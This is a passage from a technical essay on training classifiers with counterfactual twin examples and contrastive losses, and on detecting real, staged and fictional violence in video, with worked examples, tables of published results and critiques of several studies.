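e^(β *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁻)),

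where *f*(*x*) is the representation of *x* and the dot is the inner product, which is larger for more similar examples. With β = 0, all negatives have equal weight. With β = 1, a negative whose inner product with *x* is 2 has about 7.4 times the weight of one whose inner product is 0. The program computes these weights from examples already in the batch, so it doesn't have to search for new ones.

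Robinson and colleagues designed the method for unlabelled data, where some supposed negatives belong to the same class as *x*. To correct for this, they replace the average over negatives with

(*A* − π*B*) / (1 − π).

*A* is the weighted average of e^(*f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*⁻)) over the whole pool, *B* is the same average over examples of *x*'s own class, and π is that class's share of the pool. Without labels, *B* has to be estimated from altered copies of *x*, such as crops of the same image.

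A simple classifier trained on the representations was more accurate than one trained on representations from SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, by 7.3 percentage points on the STL10 image collection and 3 points on CIFAR100. On the easier CIFAR10, a slight gain disappeared as the number of negatives grew. Training was also faster on STL10, where 60 passes through the data matched 400 passes of SimCLR.

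### Gradient supervision

A classifier's gradient with respect to its input gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. Teney and colleagues train this direction to match the difference between twins. If *g* is the gradient and *d* is the difference, taken from the harmless twin to the violent one, the additional loss is

L_GS = 1 − (*g*·*d*) / (|*g*| |*d*|).

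The total loss is L_CE + λL_GS, where λ weights the second term. L_GS is 0 when the two directions are the same and 2 when they are opposite.

In the two-feature example, the gradient of the score is the pair of weights, which is (0.5, 0.4) after the first step on the original clips. The twins differ by (2, 0). The cosine between these directions is 0.78, so L_GS is 0.22, and reducing it means lowering *v* relative to *u*. Gradient supervision thus constrains how the score changes between the two clips, in addition to the scores themselves, which cross-entropy already constrains. The method needs two extra backward passes per batch. It also relies on the twins being close together and differing in little besides the decisive feature.

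Adding gradient supervision to cross-entropy on the film reviews raised accuracy from 88.7% to 91.2% on edited reviews and from 63.1% to 65.4% on Twitter messages. When Teney and colleagues replaced the real pairs with random ones, accuracy on both original and edited reviews fell to about 50%. The benefit therefore came from knowing which examples belonged together, not from constraining the gradient itself.

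They also tried photographs in which a program had painted over one object. On combinations of objects absent from training, mean average precision, which measures how well the correct objects rank above the wrong ones, rose from 56.0% to 57.7%. With random pairs, it was 56.1%.

### PairCFR

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, combine pairs with a contrastive loss. They worry that cross-entropy on twins makes a model concentrate on the edited words and neglect the rest of the sentence, so that it may recognise "good" and still misread "not that good". Raising the weight of an edited feature raises one twin's score and lowers the other's, which helps with both. An unedited feature appears in both twins, so raising its weight moves both scores in the same direction, helping with one twin and hurting with the other.

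PairCFR puts each original and its twin in the same batch and minimises

L = λL_con + (1 − λ)L_CE.

The twin is one of the negatives in L_con, along with every other example in the batch that has a different label. These other examples differ from *x* in much more than the edited words, so Qiu and colleagues argue that they make the model use a broader range of features.

They support this with a derivation for a network that multiplies the input by a single matrix *W*. One negative contributes

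(1/τ) *P* (*x x*⁻ᵀ + *x*⁻ *x*ᵀ) *W*

to the gradient, where *P* is that negative's share of the denominator in L_con, averaged over the same-class examples. The matrix in brackets contains a product for every combination of a feature of *x* with a feature of *x*⁻, so the update can involve every feature, edited or not.

This is weaker than the paper's claim to prove that the model uses more features. The matrix also includes products of spurious features. In the two-feature example, *b* is equally common in both classes once every clip has a twin, so a representation that contains only *c* gives the lowest possible contrastive loss. The support for PairCFR therefore comes from its experiments.

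Qiu and colleagues trained four language models on the edited film reviews and inference examples from Kaushik and colleagues, then tested them on collections from other sources. The table gives average accuracy for BERT, a widely used model from 2018. For the first row, BERT was trained only on unedited examples, with the same total number of examples as in the other rows.

| Training of BERT | Sentiment, four other collections | Inference, five other test sets |
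|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data, cross-entropy | 85.4% | 52.4% |
| Twins shuffled, cross-entropy | 86.3% | 52.7% |
| Twins in the same batch, cross-entropy | 86.6% | 53.5% |
| Twins shuffled, both losses | 87.2% | 54.2% |
| Twins in the same batch, both losses (PairCFR) | 87.7% | 55.6% |

The contrastive term accounts for more of the gain than the pairing, and the two together work best. The improvement over plain cross-entropy on the same pairs is consistent but small, at 1.3 points for sentiment and 2.9 for inference. Inference accuracy is still low at 55.6%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

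PairCFR also did slightly better than earlier ways of using the twins. With BERT, gradient supervision reached 86.6% on sentiment and 54.2% on inference. A method by Fan and colleagues, which favours features that work on both original and edited data, reached 86.3% and 54.8%. With a larger model, T5, gradient supervision did worse on sentiment than plain cross-entropy, at 86.2% against 88.1%. Teney and colleagues' gains with simple networks may not carry over to networks already trained on large amounts of text.

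### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Bae and colleagues had a language model generate the twins and also used same-label copies. To make the copies, they blanked out words whose part of speech made little difference to accuracy, such as "an" and "the". Alongside cross-entropy they used a triplet loss,

L = max(0, *d*(*x*, *x*⁺) − *d*(*x*, *x*⁻) + *m*),

where *d* is the distance between two representations, *x*⁺ is the blanked copy and *x*⁻ is the twin. The loss is zero once the twin is farther from *x* than the copy is by at least the margin *m*.

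Compared with ordinary training, the method raised average accuracy from 88.2% to 93.1% on sentiment and from 76.2% to 79.6% on inference. On the sexism task it reached 88.3%, slightly below the 89.5% from training on human-edited twins with cross-entropy. On sentiment collections from other sources, generated twins alone gave 89.6% and the full method gave 92.2%. The full method added both the copies and the triplet loss, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

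*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method for training small language models to judge whether a response meets a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. One language model writes a twin of each response with the opposite label, and a second model checks the pair in both orders. The judge then trains on the original responses one at a time and on questions about which response in a pair meets the criterion. After training, it judges one response at a time.

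A simplified version of that question shows how it differs from adding labelled twins. If the loss depends only on the difference between the twins' scores, *b* cancels, and the first update is 1 for *c* and 0 for *b*. Mixing these pairs equally with the original clips gives 0.75 for *c* and 0.2 for *b*. The questions strengthen *c* but don't push *b* back to zero. This helps if *b* is real evidence but hurts if it is spurious.

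Zangooei and colleagues state two similar conditions for such questions to help. The best weights for single responses should already be nearly optimal for the comparisons, and the comparison loss should change steeply along the directions that decide the criterion. They conjecture that minimal twins made from the same responses meet both conditions.

The experiment covered six criteria and used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as the judge. Adding comparisons to the single responses in the training set raised the average macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is, from 87.9 to 90.4. Scores improved on all six criteria. Training only on comparisons gave 75.9, so the judge still needed single responses. The combined training set was also larger, which may explain some of the gain. The judge scored 11.8 points higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best general-purpose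 model tested, but that model had no training on these criteria.

*SpurCon* (2026), a later method that doesn't need matched pairs, applies a weighted contrastive loss to medical images whose spurious features experts can name. Experts mark a few images for each feature, and the method averages those images' representations to infer the spurious features of the rest.

### Practical failures

Mislabelled twins reduce the weight that training gives the decisive feature. Suppose one edit in five fails to change *c*, but the twin gets a flipped label anyway. The average of *y* × *c* is then 1 for the originals and 0.6 for the twins, or 0.8 overall, so the first update for *c* falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Gradient supervision would suffer more, because the two members of a failed pair differ only in irrelevant ways.

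*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares twins of different quality for classifiers that judge opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Ordinary training gave 87.2% accuracy on the usual test and 62.8% on edited pairs. Training with twins made with a word list gave 86.8% and 64.1%, and training with validated twins gave 88.4% and 74.6%. In *Macro* (2026), twins from one generator lowered accuracy on two classification tasks, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while twins from a better generator raised it on both.

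Positives mislabelled as hard negatives are especially harmful when the loss gives more weight to similar examples. Suppose 10% of the supposed negatives are unnoticed assaults whose inner product with a known assault is 2, and the rest have an inner product of 0. With β = 1, the unnoticed assaults receive 45% of the total weight. With β = 2, they receive 86%, so training mostly separates assaults from one another.

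In Robinson and colleagues' method, a higher β gives more weight to negatives that resemble the example they are compared with. Raising β didn't always help when the researchers had no labels. When they used labels to identify and correct for true positives, accuracy rose with β and then levelled off. A developer with labelled data can remove known positives from the negatives. If many labels are doubtful, a smaller β is safer.

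Ordinary shuffling almost always puts twins in different batches. With Kaushik and colleagues' 3,414 training reviews and batches of 16, the chance that an example's twin lands in the same batch is 15 in 3,413, or about 0.4%. Training with cross-entropy can still work because the twins' contributions to *b* roughly cancel over a full pass through the data. But a contrastive loss computed within each batch will hardly ever compare the twins, so the program has to put them in the same batch.

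Putting both members of a pair in the same batch doesn't always improve accuracy. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on three of the five inference tests when T5 was trained with cross-entropy alone. Batch size also matters, because in a very large batch an example's twin is one negative among many. In their tests, accuracy first rose with batch size, then levelled off or fell slightly.

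An example and its twin should never be split between training and test data, because a classifier that has memorised one may recognise the other. It is safest to divide the original examples first and make the twins afterwards, as Zangooei and colleagues did.

Too many look-alikes can make a classifier worse on ordinary inputs. BERT's accuracy on inference examples from the original source was 78.9% after ordinary training, 73.5% with twins and cross-entropy, and 75.4% with PairCFR. The two-feature classifier shows one possible reason. If *b* equals *y* in 90% of the clips the classifier will be used on, and *c* is invisible in some of them, then a classifier that uses *b* gets 90% of the clips without a visible *c* right, while one trained on a full set of twins does no better than chance on them.

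If every violent clip has a non-violent twin, exactly half the training data is violent, however rare violence is in practice. If one ordinary clip in 100 is violent, a clip with no useful evidence should score about 0.01. A classifier with a bias term, trained only on balanced pairs, will give it about 0.5.

Adding more twins per original helps only if they differ from one another. *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals* (2025) found that gains shrank as more examples were generated per training point, possibly because the examples were too similar. Qiu and colleagues used inference data with up to four different human edits per original. T5's average accuracy on the other test sets rose from 58.6% with one edit to 64.5% with four. Training on 20,000 ordinary examples gave 61.2%, but most of the difference between this and the four-edit result came from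 a single test, in which the two sentences share many words.

Developers can choose to give only some of the examples a twin. If one clip in four has a twin, the first update for *b* is 0.24, compared with 0.4 when no clips have twins and 0 when they all do. To choose the share, developers need two validation sets, one of ordinary clips in realistic proportions and one of pairs, because a change that improves results on one set can worsen them on the other.

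## Real, staged and fictional violence in video

In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. The stream ran for 17 minutes without setting off Facebook's detection systems.

Rosen blamed a lack of training data. Facebook's classifiers needed many thousands of examples of each kind of content, and the company had enough for nudity, terrorist propaganda and most kinds of graphic violence. It had far too few videos of massacres filmed by the killer, because such events are rare. More examples of shootings would have solved only part of the problem, because the classifier also had to avoid flagging similar-looking video games streamed on the same service.

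No viewer flagged the attack during the live stream either. The stream had fewer than 200 views while it was live, and the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. At the time, Facebook fast-tracked reports on recently ended streams only if they concerned suicide, and this user had given another reason. Facebook removed the video after the New Zealand police contacted the company. By then the video had about 4,000 views.

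### Footage from police training

Six months later, Facebook turned to staged shootings for more training data. According to its *Combating Hate and Extremism* (2019), the company was working with officials in the United States and Britain to get camera footage from their firearms training. It wanted to detect real first-person violence better and to stop flagging films and video games by mistake.

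Baynes (2019), in *Facebook to use Met Police firearms videos to detect live-streamed terror attacks*, reported that in the London part of the plan, Facebook would provide body cameras for the Metropolitan Police's firearms officers to wear during exercises, so that the footage would show a shooting from the gunman's perspective. The Home Office would also get the footage to share with other technology companies. Filming had begun by 24 October, when Thompson (2019), in *MPS firearms officers begin filming training for counter-terror initiative*, described scenarios ranging from terrorist incidents to hostage situations, on land, on public transport and on water.

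The press did not always report both aims. The Associated Press's *Facebook to train AI systems using police video* (2019) mentions films and games, but Baynes and Thompson write only about detecting attacks. Police footage directly helps a classifier detect attacks, but it can help with films and games only if the training set also contains film and game clips labelled harmless.

These announcements date from before the filming or its first weeks, so they describe what Facebook hoped for and give no error rates.

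### What the leaked papers recorded

Later evidence came from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen gave to *The Wall Street Journal*. The opening of the *Journal*'s article, which Fox Business carried as *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, reports that Facebook's AI could not consistently identify first-person shooting videos. According to Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021), Facebook's tools had labelled livestreams by mass shooters as paintball games or a trip through a carwash, and cockfights as a car crash.

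The carwash label is harder to explain than the paintball label, which is the error one would expect from a classifier trained on too few real shootings. Paintball videos also show people aiming guns at each other from the shooter's viewpoint, and are presumably far more common.

According to the documents, Facebook employees also estimated in March 2021 that the posts removed by automated tools accounted for 0.6% of views of violence and incitement. Fox Business describes the same figure as a share of violating content. To make such estimates, Facebook ran its tools on a sample of posts and had human moderators check the results. Andy Stone, a company spokesperson, replied that the figures left out measures other than removal, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people. He also said that violating content was becoming less common on the platform.

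Stone's reply has some force, because 0.6% is the share of violent posts that were removed, not the share that the classifiers recognised. When a classifier was not certain enough for a removal, Facebook showed the post less often. Company insiders told the *Journal* that the leadership worried more about removing too many posts than too few, so engineers tended to train models to avoid false positives. The low figure reflects this cautious policy as well as weak classifiers, and it covers written incitement as well as video.

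The figure also can't show whether the police footage helped. Ars Technica doesn't date the mislabelled livestreams, so they may be older than the footage. A fair test would be to run the classifier on the same real shootings and games before and after training on the police footage, with the threshold set to give the same false-positive rate both times.

### Stand-in or look-alike

Staged footage, such as video of a police exercise, can be used to train a classifier in two ways that require opposite labels. It can stand in for real violence, which is too rare or too dangerous to film. The footage is then labeled "violent", even though nobody is shot, so that the classifier learns what an attack looks like. Staged footage can also serve as a look-alike, labeled "harmless", which the classifier must learn to tell from real violence.

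| Use of staged fights | Violent examples | Harmless examples | What the classifier can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Staged fights | Ordinary scenes | To recognise a fight, real or not |
| Look-alike | Real fights | Staged fights and ordinary scenes | To recognise a fight and rule out signs of staging |

A classifier trained with acted fights as stand-ins for real violence should flag a fight in a film, which is correct according to its labels. If acted fights were instead labeled as look-alikes, the classifier should let the scene pass. Either behavior can be right, depending on the use. The first may be enough for a bus company that wants to detect passengers hitting each other, since staged fights are rare on buses, but a video platform needs the second.

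Merging collections with different labelling policies can cause errors. *Deep learning for automatic violence detection* (Sernani, Falcionelli and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used collection of 200 film clips, half of them labelled "fight". Suppose a developer adds 100 such fights to 300 similar film fights that another team labelled harmless. If nothing visible separates the two groups, the best score the classifier can give each film fight is 0.25, the proportion labelled "fight". With the threshold at 0.5, it labels them all harmless, and it may do the same to real fights that look like film fights.

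Facebook's plan was more complicated because it involved staged footage in both classes. If the police exercises count as violent and the films and games as harmless, a network could not separate them by whether the violence is real, because all of it is staged. It could instead use computer graphics, film editing or the picture quality of a body camera. These cues would work on most game streams but fail on a paintball match filmed with a helmet camera, because the picture quality would be similar to that of the police footage.

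The developer could add paintball videos as harmless examples. The network might then tell staged gunfights from real ones by masks and splashes of paint, and uniforms and training buildings could become spurious features of violence. As with traces of the production process, the remedy is to record the same officers wearing the same cameras in the same buildings while nothing violent happens, and to label those recordings "harmless".

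### Hugs, claps and high fives

Actors performed the hugs as well as the fights in the AIRTLab dataset, so a classifier can't tell them apart by detecting acting. Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues filmed two to four people at a time in one room in Ancona, Italy, and described the dataset in *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos* (2020). A phone and a wide-angle action camera recorded each performance from different corners, so the 115 violent performances gave 230 clips and the 60 harmless ones gave 120. The clips average 5.6 seconds.

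For the violent clips, the actors kicked, punched, slapped, choked and pushed each other. They also used a toy gun, a toy knife and a cane in bubble wrap. The harmless clips show fast movements and physical contact that earlier classifiers had mistaken for violence, including hugs, claps, high fives, celebrations and gestures. Greetings are the most common harmless action, with 33 occurrences, followed by hugs with 16. High fives occur six times.

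These are look-alikes, but they do not form opposite-label pairs with the violent clips. A hug differs from a punch in many ways at once, and no harmless action on the list is a punch that stops short. None of the harmless actions involves a weapon, so a network could correctly label the 65 clubbings, stabbings and gunshots among the 208 violent actions just by detecting an object in somebody's hand.

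Sernani and colleagues trained three main models on the dataset. Two used C3D, a network already trained to recognise sports in a large video collection. One of these passed C3D's features to a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that draws a single boundary between the classes, and the other passed them to newly trained network layers. The third was a ConvLSTM with no earlier training, which processes frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. Each model labelled chunks of 16 frames, about half a second of video.

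The table gives the error rates on AIRTLab and on a collection of ice hockey clips, half of them fights.

| Model | AIRTLab: false positives | AIRTLab: false negatives | Hockey: false positives | Hockey: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D and support vector machine | 5.9% | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| C3D and new layers | 8.9% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| ConvLSTM | 5.2% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 3.6% |

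All three models flagged harmless AIRTLab chunks more often than they missed violent ones. Sernani and colleagues take this as confirmation that the hugs and high fives are hard to classify, but acknowledge that the dataset's imbalance may have contributed. Two thirds of the AIRTLab chunks are violent, so a model makes fewer errors if it labels uncertain chunks as violent. On the hockey clips, which are evenly divided, the two error rates are close together.

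Other results make the excess of false positives hard to interpret. On crowd scenes from YouTube, which were not designed to provoke false alarms, the ConvLSTM flagged 31% of the harmless chunks and missed 5% of the violent ones. Sernani and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two classes and the small amount of data. Of the ten models they tried that were built on networks for still images, three reached 67% accuracy by labelling every AIRTLab chunk violent.

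The low error rates in the table are probably also too optimistic. Sernani and colleagues randomly split the data five times into 2,829 chunks for training and 708 for testing. They appear to have split it by chunk, and an average clip contains about ten chunks. Almost every test chunk would then have had others from the same clip in the training data, showing the same people doing the same thing in the same clothes. The training data could also have included the second camera's view of the performance. As with twins, all the chunks from one performance, from both cameras, belong on the same side of the split.

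The experiment also has no baseline model trained on AIRTLab without the hugs and claps, so the results don't show how many false alarms those clips prevented. To measure this, one could train two copies of a network on the same violent clips, adding clips of hugs to one training set and an equal number of clips of people talking or walking to the other. One could then test both networks on clips of new people hugging in another room and compare their false-positive rates.

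### From real fights to acted ones

A cross-dataset test trains a classifier on one collection of videos and tests it on another gathered separately, which makes it harder for the classifier to succeed by recognising a room or a performer. *Bus Violence* (Ciampi, Foszner and colleagues, 2022) took classifiers trained on general violence footage, mostly from surveillance cameras, and tested them on acted violence in a bus.

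Ten actors performed set actions for three cameras on a hired bus as it drove and stopped in a closed area. They also got on and off the bus, and changed clothes between scenes. Of the three hours of filming, one was for violence and two were for harmless behaviour. Three people labelled the short clips, and two more checked the labels. The final collection has 700 violent and 700 harmless clips, none longer than 48 frames, or about two seconds.

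Ciampi and colleagues trained six kinds of network on each of three existing collections. Each network saw either the ordinary colour frames or only the changes from one frame to the next. They repeated the training five times with different divisions of the data and tested every version on all 1,400 bus clips. For each training collection, the table shows the combination of network and input with the highest average accuracy over the five runs.

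| Training collection | Best network | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance Camera Fight, 300 clips | SlowFast | 76.0% | 3.6% | 44.5% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations, 2,000 clips | ResNet 3D | 65.2% | 31.9% | 37.7% |
| RWF-2000, 2,000 clips | SlowFast | 58.6% | 0.4% | 82.5% |

Half of the clips are violent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Training on the smallest collection gave the best result, so the number of clips was not the main problem. Most networks raised few false alarms but missed much of the violence. Ciampi and colleagues consider missed violence more serious than false alarms on a bus, where an alarm could bring help.

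The low false-positive rates don't show that the networks can handle look-alikes. The passengers in the harmless clips only sit, stand or walk, so a network that flags every hug as violent could still do well on this test.

A badly placed threshold accounts for part of the misses. Ciampi and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random violent clip gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For the SlowFast network trained on RWF-2000, it was 0.78, although the network missed 82.5% of the violence. The network ranked the clips fairly well but gave most violent ones a score below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of the violence but raise more false alarms. The bus company would need some labelled footage from its own buses to choose the threshold.

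The definition of violence may account for more of the misses. In the bus collection, violence includes kicking and tearing at the bus's equipment and snatching things from other passengers. A classifier trained mainly on fights is unlikely to flag a stolen bag. That miss would come from a difference in labelling rules, so better recognition of fights would not correct it.

The test changed several things at once. The training collections came from fixed cameras, while the bus clips have moving backgrounds, changing light and unusual camera angles. Ciampi and colleagues suspect that the light, angles and poor picture quality caused the drop, so their results can't show how much of it, if any, came from the violence being acted.

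### From acted fights to real ones

Hasibuan, Dewi and Ichwan (2026), in *Performance Analysis of X3D-XS Architecture for Cross-Domain Real-World Violence Detection*, ran a test in roughly the opposite direction. They trained X3D-XS, a small, fast video network, separately on AIRTLab, hockey fights and film fights, and on all three together. They then tested each version on Real-Life Violence Situations, a collection of 2,000 YouTube clips from security cameras, dashboard cameras and phones.

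Hasibuan and colleagues highlight the combined version's recall of 94.28%. Recall is the share of violent clips that the classifier flags, so this version missed about one in 17. But a program that flags every clip has a recall of 100%, so the result means little without the false-positive rate. They don't report that rate, but their other figures imply it.

Let *v* be the share of test clips that are violent. The combined version correctly flagged 0.943*v* of all clips. Its precision, the share of flagged clips that really are violent, was 0.582. The wrongly flagged clips were therefore

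0.943*v* × (1/0.582 − 1) ≈ 0.677*v*.

Accuracy is the share of violent clips correctly flagged plus the share of harmless clips correctly passed:

0.943*v* + (1 − *v*) − 0.677*v* = 0.626.

This gives *v* ≈ 0.51. Dividing the wrongly flagged clips by all harmless clips gives 0.677 × 0.51 / 0.49, or about 0.70. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation.

| Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
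|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRTLab | 60.2% | 57.4% | 84.8% | about 65% |
| Hockey fights | 61.2% | 67.1% | 46.7% | about 24% |
| Film fights | 49.5% | 50.3% | 92.4% | about 95% |
| All three | 62.6% | 58.2% | 94.3% | about 70% |

The version trained on the combined sources flagged about 82% of clips and caught 94% of the violent ones. Flagging 82% of clips at random would have caught about 82% of them. The version trained only on film fights had already caught 92.4%, so combining the sources added little recall. Its accuracy was only 1.4 points higher than that of the version trained on hockey.

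Hasibuan and colleagues call this a "safety-first" result because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, whereas missing a real attack has serious consequences. The argument works when false alarms are few. A classifier that flags 70% of harmless clips leaves reviewers watching most of the footage, which is the situation Rosen warned about. The problem would be worse outside the test, where far fewer than half of all clips are violent.

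Hasibuan and colleagues also misdescribe the AIRTLab clips as real violent events from security cameras and users' videos. Actors performed every clip, as Bianculli and colleagues explain, so the 60.2% accuracy does not support the paper's conclusion that a small amount of real footage is not enough. Of the three sources, only the hockey collection shows real fights. Training on it gave the lowest false-positive rate and the highest precision, but the network missed more than half of the violence, perhaps because few fights on YouTube take place on ice.

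The AIRTLab row suggests that training on hugs and high fives filmed in one room does little to prevent false alarms on footage from elsewhere. A network trained on AIRTLab flagged about 65% of harmless YouTube clips. In Sernani and colleagues' tests within AIRTLab, the three main models flagged between 5% and 9% of harmless chunks. The networks were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. The network trained on films, which had no purpose-made look-alikes, flagged about 95% of the harmless YouTube clips. The hugs could therefore have helped somewhat, but the films also differ from AIRTLab in camera work, editing and number of clips.

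Together, the bus and YouTube tests suggest that actors hold back, so a classifier trained on real fights misses the milder acted ones, while one trained on acted fights flags many harmless clips as violent. Some results fit this explanation poorly. The network trained on real hockey fights also missed most of the real violence on YouTube, and the ResNet 3D network trained on Real-Life Violence Situations flagged almost a third of the harmless bus clips.

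Neither test can isolate the effect of acting, because neither has real and staged clips that match in other respects. To get such clips, researchers could take security footage of real fights and have actors re-enact each one in front of the same camera, in similar clothes and at the same time of day. The camera should also record ordinary scenes on both dates, so that a new poster on the wall doesn't reveal which clips are staged. If a classifier could then tell real fights from re-enactments at places that weren't in its training data, it would have learned something about staging itself.

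### What the picture leaves open

Even with matched clips, the images would not be enough to determine why somebody uploaded a clip, whether the events took place, or whether the people involved consented. Consent is as hard to see in a hockey fight as in a shove between actors.

According to Rosen, some people shared the Christchurch video to promote the killer's actions, others out of curiosity, and others to condemn the actions. The same recording could serve any of these purposes, so the video alone could not show why someone had posted it. Facebook banned every copy, including those meant to raise awareness and legitimate excerpts in news reports, so neither its software nor its reviewers had to judge intent.

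A recording's provenance (its source and what has happened to it since) is also hard to tell from the picture. Users filmed the massacre video as it played on their televisions and computer screens, and websites cut and re-recorded it. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some showed a browser's toolbar, which can also appear in a screen recording of a game. A classifier that had learned to associate signs of screen recording with games could therefore let through a copy of the real video.

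Facebook found some of these copies by comparing soundtracks when the picture had changed too much for its matching software. But this only works for recordings that Facebook already has. To identify a new attack, a classifier has to interpret the sounds. Shouted directions from a film crew would be useful evidence of staging, but gunshots and screams would be much less useful because they are also common in games and films.

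Information about the upload can also mislead. Baynes reported that the Christchurch attacker streamed through an app designed for extreme sports enthusiasts. A classifier that used the app's name might have rated the video as more likely to be harmless. Reports from viewers would have been better evidence, but there were none during the broadcast.

A longer recording can show how a fight began and what happened afterwards, but the classifiers in these experiments are given very little of this context. Ciampi and colleagues cut their clips short so that no clip would contain both violent and harmless actions, and Sernani and colleagues' models label video in half-second chunks. A false-positive rate of 5.2% would then produce about 350 false alarms in an hour of hugs and high fives. Sernani and colleagues suggest raising the alarm only after the model labels a fixed number of consecutive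 chunks as violent.

A rule could require four flagged chunks in a row, which takes about two seconds. If the ConvLSTM's errors were independent, it would flag all four of a given set of harmless chunks about seven times in a million, and all four of a given set of violent chunks 93% of the time. But the errors are not independent, because a hug that looks like an attack in one half-second will often look like one in the next, so the rule would remove far fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests. It would also miss a single punch that lasts less than two seconds.

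Waiting is less of a problem for a livestream that lasts 17 minutes. A classifier could take a minute to look for a game's menus, a director's interruption or people getting up unhurt, and still raise the alarm with 16 minutes of the broadcast left. But during a real attack, that minute would delay the call to the police.

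## Whether training carries over to differences absent from the examples

The video tests changed the camera, the place and the kind of violence at once, so they could not show which change caused the errors. Text allows cleaner experiments because an editor can change one thing in a sentence and leave the rest alone. Researchers can then train a classifier on some kinds of edit and test it on a held-out difference, meaning one absent from the training pairs.

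### When the edits miss a decisive feature

In the earlier example with the features *c* and *b*, every twin changed the only decisive feature. We can add a second decisive feature, *d*, which is +1 if the fall begins when the hands arrive and −1 if it begins too early, and assume that, like *c*, it always agrees with the label in ordinary clips. This feature is useful when a passer-by blocks the view of the hands, because the timing of the fall may still be visible.

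The editors make twins as before, by flipping *c* and the label. They don't think of *d*, so it has the same value in both twins. Its contributions then cancel within each pair, as the background's did, so *d* gets no weight. The pairs therefore can't show whether a feature that nobody edited is decisive or spurious.

The table shows the weights after the first training step. The last column gives the score for a rehearsal in grainy footage with the hands hidden and the fall too early (*c* = 0, *d* = −1, *b* = +1). A negative score means "harmless", which is the correct label for this rehearsal.

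| Training data | Weight of *c* | Weight of *d* | Weight of *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Twins with only *c* flipped | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins with *c* and *d* flipped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A classifier with ordinary training labels the clip correctly by a small margin, despite the misleading background. A classifier trained on the incomplete twins has no usable evidence, so it can only guess.

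*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) analyses a more general version. In its model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature equals *y* times a fixed mean, plus random noise. The classifier is linear and has unlimited training data. To flip a label, an editor moves the decisive features to the average of the opposite class. If the edits move every decisive feature and no spurious one, training on both originals and twins recovers the ideal weights exactly. The editors don't need to know which features are spurious. But any decisive feature they never move gets a weight of zero.

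Whether incomplete pairs are worse than no pairs depends on how much the editors missed. Suppose all the noise has a variance of 1, the squared means of the decisive features add up to 1, and so do those of the spurious features. Let *m* be the part of the decisive total that belongs to edited features. In the test, the spurious features no longer have any connection with the label. The error is the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the ideal classifier's score. It is 1/6 for ordinary training, and for incomplete pairs it is

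(1 − *m*) / (2(1 + *m*)).

Incomplete pairs are therefore worse when *m* is below 1/2. Their error is 0.30 when *m* = 0.25 and 0.07 when *m* = 0.75. Joshi and He put the limit at about 0.767, but their proof leaves out the correlation between edited and unedited decisive features, which arises because both vary with the label. Including this correlation gives a limit of 1/2.

The limit also depends on the test. If the spurious features reversed at test time, so that grainy footage went with harmless clips, the error of ordinary training would rise from 1/6 to 7/18, and incomplete pairs would be worse only if *m* were below 1/8. The same pairs can therefore do worse than ordinary training on one test and better on another, depending on how much the spurious features mislead ordinary training on each.

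### Training on one kind of edit

To see whether real classifiers behave this way, Joshi and He took the inference examples that Kaushik's workers had edited and sorted the edits into six types by rule:

- Negation adds or removes a word such as "not".
- A quantity edit changes a number or amount, as from "many children" to "three children".
- Word replacement swaps single words of the same grammatical kind, such as "swimming" for "running".
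- Insertion only adds words.
- Deletion only removes them.
- Phrase replacement swaps a short phrase and leaves the rest of the sentence's structure alone, as from "saw" to "had just met".

Only word replacement, insertion and phrase replacement had enough examples for training. Each training set held 700 originals and their 700 edited versions. For comparison, Joshi and He also drew a set of 1,400 examples from the ordinary data. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more prior training on text, and averaged five runs. The table gives the accuracy on pairs of each type.

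| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replacements | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

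Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points and lowered it on negations by 14. The negation test has only 80 examples, so the drop amounts to about 11 of them, but accuracy on quantities and word replacements also fell by 7 or 8 points. Accuracy did not fall on deletions, but deletions were hardly absent from the training examples, because a deletion is an insertion in reverse and the training pairs contain both versions of each sentence.

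Training on phrase replacements probably transferred best because the category is broad and overlaps with several others. Oddly, it did slightly worse than training on ordinary data when tested on phrase replacements themselves.

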